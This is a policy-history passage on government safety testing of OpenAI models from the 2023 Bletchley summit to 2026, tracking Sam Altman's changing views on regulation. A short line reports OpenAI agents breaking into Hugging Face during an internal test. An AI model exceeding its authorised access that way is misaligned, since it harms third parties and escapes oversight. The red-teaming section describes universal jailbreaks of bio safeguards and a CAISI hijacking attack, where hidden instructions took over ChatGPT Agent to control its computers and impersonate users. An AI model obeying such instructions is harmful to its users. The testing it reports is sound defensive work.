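Participants also discussed "more ambitious policies", which the Chair's Summary leaves for the summits in South Korea and France. These included putting voluntary commitments on a legal footing and requiring proof of safety before release, which might apply either to existing models or only to those above some capability threshold. Participants also discussed having governments test models early in training and developing tools to forecast a model's abilities before training starts.

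Two of the ideas came from ordinary safety engineering. Governments could set standards for how often a machine may fail or surprise its operators, and any AI running critical infrastructure could have an infallible off-switch. The government recorded concerns about open-source models, election interference and fair access to the benefits of AI, but no specific rules for them.

Altman's licensing proposal to the Senate depended on ideas that the summit postponed, and OpenAI left Bletchley with no new legal duty.

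### Critics and defenders

Some of the criticism came from Sunak's own guests. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said in the British press release that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability". Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that nobody can test a complex algorithm exhaustively, so developers must above all act swiftly when something goes wrong. She wanted every significant incident investigated, which the testing statement does not provide for.

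Labour, then in opposition, promised binding rules. According to Guernsey Press' *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* (2023), the party would require companies to report before training models above a certain capability and to run safety tests under independent oversight. President Joe Biden had already introduced some similar requirements in the United States. His executive order, signed three days before the testing session, required companies to notify the government when they trained potentially dangerous models and to share safety test results before release.

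Other critics objected to who took part. Fortune (2023) reported that civil society groups complained of being shut out, and found few firm commitments in the Declaration. Vidushi Marda, a Bangalore-based delegate from the nonprofit REAL ML, asked Perrigo why most of the civil society groups present were American or British. She found the important decisions "pretty opaque to us, even though we are in the room". Amba Kak, who accused the industry of capturing the conversation, welcomed the Declaration's attention to near-term harms. Capture is hard to prove from closed sessions, but the testing statement fits the charge reasonably well, because the companies' main duty under it was to do their own tests.

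Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day and defended the summit in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He conceded that both agreements lacked detail and that regulatory capture was a real danger, but he thought the alternative to this summit was no meeting at all rather than a better one. He argued that engineers had built the internet without any such conversation about security, and that the public still suffers the consequences every day. Gill judged that two weeks earlier the whole package would have seemed near the upper limit of what was plausible.

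LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023) reports Sunak's own defence at the closing press conference. He said that legislation takes time and that "you need to know exactly what you're legislating for". The Institute's tests would supply the evidence. He accepted that "binding requirements will likely be necessary" eventually, but said the government had the cooperation it needed so far.

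This is a good argument against writing detailed safety standards in November 2023, when the government was only starting to build its own tests, but a weaker one for leaving access voluntary. Parliament could have required companies to let the Institute examine their models without first knowing which were dangerous, and Sunak's plan for gathering evidence relied on those examinations. A law might have come too late for the models due in 2024, but it would have covered later ones. Access was still voluntary in September 2026, when Anthropic declined to let the Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

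## Testing in practice and Altman's later position, 2023 to 2026

On 17 November 2023, fifteen days after the summit, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. He returned as chief executive within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. A law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. However, Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him, later said he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

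### Slow progress on access in 2024

Sunak's government had wanted its institute ready for the models due in 2024. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the leading companies were not sharing their models with the institute. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, summarized the story in its newsletter, saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share models with the institute before release and that only London-based Google DeepMind had done so. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very difficult to implement.

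OpenAI had a better excuse for the lack of advance testing than Anthropic, which had just released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public. OpenAI's main release since the summit was GPT-4 Turbo, an improved version of an existing model, announced only four days after the summit ended. The company could argue that the "next generation" in the testing statement had not yet arrived. Still, five months after Sunak's agreement, his institute had apparently not tested any OpenAI model before its release.

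At the end of July, Altman announced on X that OpenAI was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next major model. Zhu reported on the technology site BTW that this followed a similar deal with the institute's British counterpart in June. OpenAI needed some good news about safety because in May it had disbanded Superalignment, its team for controlling superintelligence.

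The American agreement followed on 29 August. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum that set up a framework for the US institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute, part of the Commerce Department, also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

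This promise was much clearer than anything OpenAI had endorsed at Bletchley, but the announcement gives no minimum period for testing and does not say that a company must wait for the results. OpenAI also made the promise to its own government, which fits the line in the Bletchley statement about governments testing models developed in their own countries.

On 18 December 2024, the two institutes published the results of their joint testing of o1, an OpenAI model that works through a problem at length before answering. They tested its abilities in cybersecurity, biology and software development. The American testers gave it 40 public cybersecurity challenges, and it solved 45 percent of them, against 35 percent for the best of the older models they used for comparison. OpenAI had released the full model about two weeks earlier, so the public learned the results too late to consider them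 in judging whether the release should go ahead.

### Breaking OpenAI's safeguards in 2025

Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June.

On 21 July Altman and Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding. Much of it was about business, including the use of OpenAI's models in public services and possible investment in data centres. Under it, OpenAI and the institute would also share technical information about what AI systems can do and the security risks they pose. It is not legally binding and does not oblige OpenAI to submit any particular model for testing.

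By then the institute had spent more than two months attacking OpenAI's defences against biological misuse. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the exercise started in May and continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and the August release of GPT-5. The two teams met about once a week. The British testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past the safeguards on many forbidden requests, not just one.

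OpenAI gave them far more than a paying customer gets:

- prototypes of safeguards that it had not made public;
- versions of its models with some of the guardrails removed;
- its internal policy on biological misuse;
- the written reasoning of the monitoring models that watch for dangerous requests;
- tests with some protections switched off, so that the team could attack the others separately.

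It also stopped its system from banning the testers' accounts. The list does not include model weights.

The team sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some concerned product configurations that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI changed the configurations, fixed faults in how it enforced its policies, and retrained some of the classifiers that flag dangerous content. It then used the institute's jailbreaks to measure whether its monitoring had improved. Towards the end, the testers could still find universal attacks, but only with sophisticated techniques. They also set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have caught and banned a real attacker.

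CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released version. Its experts found two security flaws that they at first thought nobody could exploit. They then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, in which hidden instructions take over an AI agent, and succeeded about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computers the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

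These accounts come from OpenAI, the company being tested, which naturally chose to publish a success. The governments support the general outline. NIST wrote that CAISI's research had led to concrete security improvements, and the AI Security Institute welcomed OpenAI's account and directed readers to it.

The British exercise fulfils much of what Sunak promised at Bletchley, and it probably involved deeper access than he could have expected. But the test was somewhat different, because the team examined whether OpenAI's safeguards would stop someone from misusing a model, rather than assessing how dangerous the model was and reporting back before launch. OpenAI wrote that it had deliberately not tied the work to a single launch, and argued that continuing collaboration can be more valuable than one-off evaluations before deployment. That is probably true for an engineer trying to fix safeguards,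 but a government that wants to warn the public about a model before its release also needs the one-off evaluation.

Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, viewed such partnerships less favourably. He reported for MLex, a regulatory news service, that civil society groups saw OpenAI and Anthropic building cosier relationships with the testing bodies, and he placed this among efforts to avoid strict rules in Britain and the United States. The two views are compatible, because the testers found real weaknesses and their success also gave OpenAI a good argument that it would cooperate without a law.

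### Money for alignment research

In February 2026 OpenAI also gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, a fund the British institute runs for alignment research, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That was about a fifth of the £27 million then available. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries, and researchers could also get computing power and advice from the institute's scientists. Other backers included Amazon Web Services and Anthropic.

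Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said the hardest problems needed "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches", referring to scientific ideas rather than OpenAI's products. The grants pay outsiders to work on a problem that OpenAI also faces, but they give nobody the right to examine an OpenAI model. OpenAI could pay for all 60 projects and still refuse the institute access to its next release. The contribution is therefore little evidence of whether the company kept its word on testing. It also makes the institute partly dependent, for this one programme, on a company whose models it evaluates.

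### Government reviews in 2026

The AI Security Institute now says it has access to leading models before deployment. It lists more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, and its vice-chair, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. But the most important reviews of OpenAI's models in 2026 took place in Washington.

President Donald Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government their models for up to 30 days of testing before full release. In July, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) that officials were already testing models for cyber abilities but had not finished the rules for doing so. He wanted a consistent process. OpenAI had also agreed to release its GPT-5.6 models first to a group of government-approved partners, according to SiliconANGLE's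 *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

The administration then reviewed Astra, the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI says this level requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. "But we of course did it," Altman said of the voluntary review in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He added that working closely with the safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would become more important as models improved. However, the review he confirmed was American, and the White House did not plan to publish the framework behind it, so outsiders can know that the government reviewed Astra but not what it looked for or what would have counted as a bad result.

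Testing before release would also have missed an incident that embarrassed OpenAI in July 2026. Its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test, while OpenAI was still working on the system.

### Altman returns to the Senate

On 8 May 2025 Altman testified at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on how to beat China at AI. It was his first testimony to Congress since he had asked it to create a licensing agency two years earlier. Fortune (2025) described the lawmakers as largely friendly and deferential.

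The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be if America followed the European Union and created a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied (Lima-Strong 2025, *Transcript*). He argued that an American company needs computing power, algorithms and data to make the best models, and that if rules held it back on any of these, people would use a better product from somewhere else. He was nervous about governments setting standards too early and preferred that the industry work them out first, after which a government body could adopt them.

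Earlier, Senator Maria Cantwell had asked all four witnesses whether the country needed NIST, the federal standards agency, to set standards for AI. Three said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

Lima-Strong summarized Altman's "disastrous" answer as a rejection of any requirement that developers vet their systems before release, but Altman did not go that far. He was answering a loaded question from Cruz about government approval. Senator Brian Schatz then remarked that nobody on the committee was proposing European-style approval, and asked whether the companies could regulate themselves. Altman said no, "some policy is good". He also told Senator Amy Klobuchar that rules based on the level of risk made sense to him.

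Even so, his position had clearly changed since 2023, when he proposed licences and compulsory tests, which amount to a system of prior approval. He gave Schatz a partial explanation, saying that "as I've learned more about how the world works" he had become more afraid that regulation could go too far, with really bad consequences.

### From Delhi to Évian

Altman sounded more worried at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. Near the end of his speech, according to the transcript published by Digital Watch, he said the world obviously and urgently needed regulation or safeguards, as it had for other powerful technologies. AFP based the headline of its report, *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026), on this passage. Altman also said the world might need "something like the IAEA" to coordinate between countries and respond quickly to changing circumstances.

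Most of the speech was about who should hold power over AI. Altman thought early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, and that by the end of 2028 data centres could hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than people did. He warned that leaving the technology to one company or country could lead to ruin, and argued that sharing control meant accepting that some things would go wrong to avoid one enormous failure. This is a reasonable argument against a monopoly, but it is less reassuring about biological weapons, because spreading the technology widely also spreads the means to do harm. Altman himself said that capable open models for biology could help people create new pathogens and that society would have to build defences.

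That spring, OpenAI published a set of policy ideas for superintelligence that Altman compared to the New Deal. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reported that critics called them a cover for "regulatory nihilism". In June the company published a more concrete plan for the United States. *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (OpenAI, 2026) calls for a national framework built on the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and for a stronger CAISI.

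Altman went to Washington that month and, according to people familiar with his message, asked Congress to spend more on AI testing at the Commerce Department, hire scientists who understood cybersecurity and biological weapons, and reject any requirement that models get federal approval before release. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* described this as a request for the capacity to evaluate models without the authority to block them.

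On 17 June Altman joined the G7 leaders for lunch at Évian in the French Alps. Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who had met Sunak with him in 2023, also attended. No press attended, so the public again has only part of what Altman said. The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026) relied on excerpts that OpenAI released, while Axios' *New global order* confirmed further remarks. Altman told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," and later added, "No single lab should be making the decisions."

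Altman proposed an international forum that would set accepted standards for testing, provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and give nations a place to cooperate. Semafor, citing an OpenAI official, reported that Canadian prime minister Mark Carney compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, which he used to chair. That board coordinates financial regulators but cannot force countries to follow its recommendations, so the comparison suggests a much weaker body than a nuclear inspectorate.

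The leaders had an immediate reason to listen, because a week earlier the Trump administration had cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models over security concerns. In a *Financial Times* article on 1 July, Altman proposed that the United States lead the forum, which would make the technology available to countries and companies that followed its rules. It could also govern the labs and guard against "the commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing". SiliconANGLE pointed out that inspectors can examine an aircraft or an enrichment plant, but outsiders can barely see into the data centres where companies train their models. Analysts at Brookings, an American think tank, advised the G7 to accept the offer only if governments and civil society took part and the results were enforceable.

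### September 2026

OpenAI changed its position again after Astra. On 9 September it called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do, including common testing, independent assessment and incident reporting. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote that OpenAI now supported some California bills it had previously declined to endorse, because capabilities had recently jumped. He also wanted international standards for deciding when to slow or stop development.

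Altman backed a call by Amodei to "pace the frontier", and on 14 September he explained how OpenAI would do it. He welcomed a federal framework but said the company would not wait for legislation, or for an antitrust exemption that would let competitors coordinate. OpenAI was now writing safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough, before any training run it expected to raise capabilities significantly. *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) notes Altman's admission that the industry's older safety frameworks had concentrated on releasing finished models and neglected what happens while a company develops them.

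He took the argument to the UN Security Council on 23 September, at its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, reports that he called any level of catastrophic risk unacceptable, whether people put it at 10 percent or 0.1 percent. He said companies should not train models unless they could make a strong case that people would keep control of them. He also wanted rapid reporting of incidents and common tests that would let countries compare evidence and check compliance. He said OpenAI had "unilaterally slowed down in the past" and would do so in the future.

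ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported that Trump said the United States "rejects" a global approach to governing AI. That is a serious problem for a plan that depends on American leadership.

### Retreat or consistency

One reading of this record is that Altman retreated once regulation became a real possibility and the mood in Washington turned against it. In 2023 he wanted an agency that could take away a company's licence. In 2025 he told a Republican chairman that prior approval would be disastrous, and in 2026 he lobbied against it. His international proposal also softened. The body he and his co-founders described in May 2023 could inspect systems and restrict their deployment, while the forum he proposed to the G7 would mainly set standards and reward countries that followed them.

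The kinder reading is that Altman has always wanted light national rules for most AI and global coordination for the most powerful systems. Much of his record supports this. He told senators in 2023 that he did not have current models in mind for licensing, and he has repeatedly returned to the IAEA comparison. He has also supported outside testing throughout. The pacing he endorsed in September 2026 resembles his proposal three years earlier that leading developers cap the yearly growth in AI capability.

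This second reading fits Altman's position on testing well and his position on the international body fairly well, but it doesn't fit his position on licensing. He wanted to exempt the models of 2023 from strict rules because he thought they were too weak to need them. By February 2026 he thought superintelligence might be two years away, and by September OpenAI had rated one of its models critical for cyber capability. If his view had stayed the same, this was the time to ask for the licensing agency. Instead, he asked for money for testers and urged Congress not to let the government withhold approval.

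Altman's position was stricter in September than in June, and it may still be changing. Mandatory independent assessments would be a real constraint on OpenAI. A rule against training a model without a strong safety case could be stricter than requiring a licence to release one, depending on who decides whether the case is strong enough. OpenAI currently decides this for the safety cases it writes.
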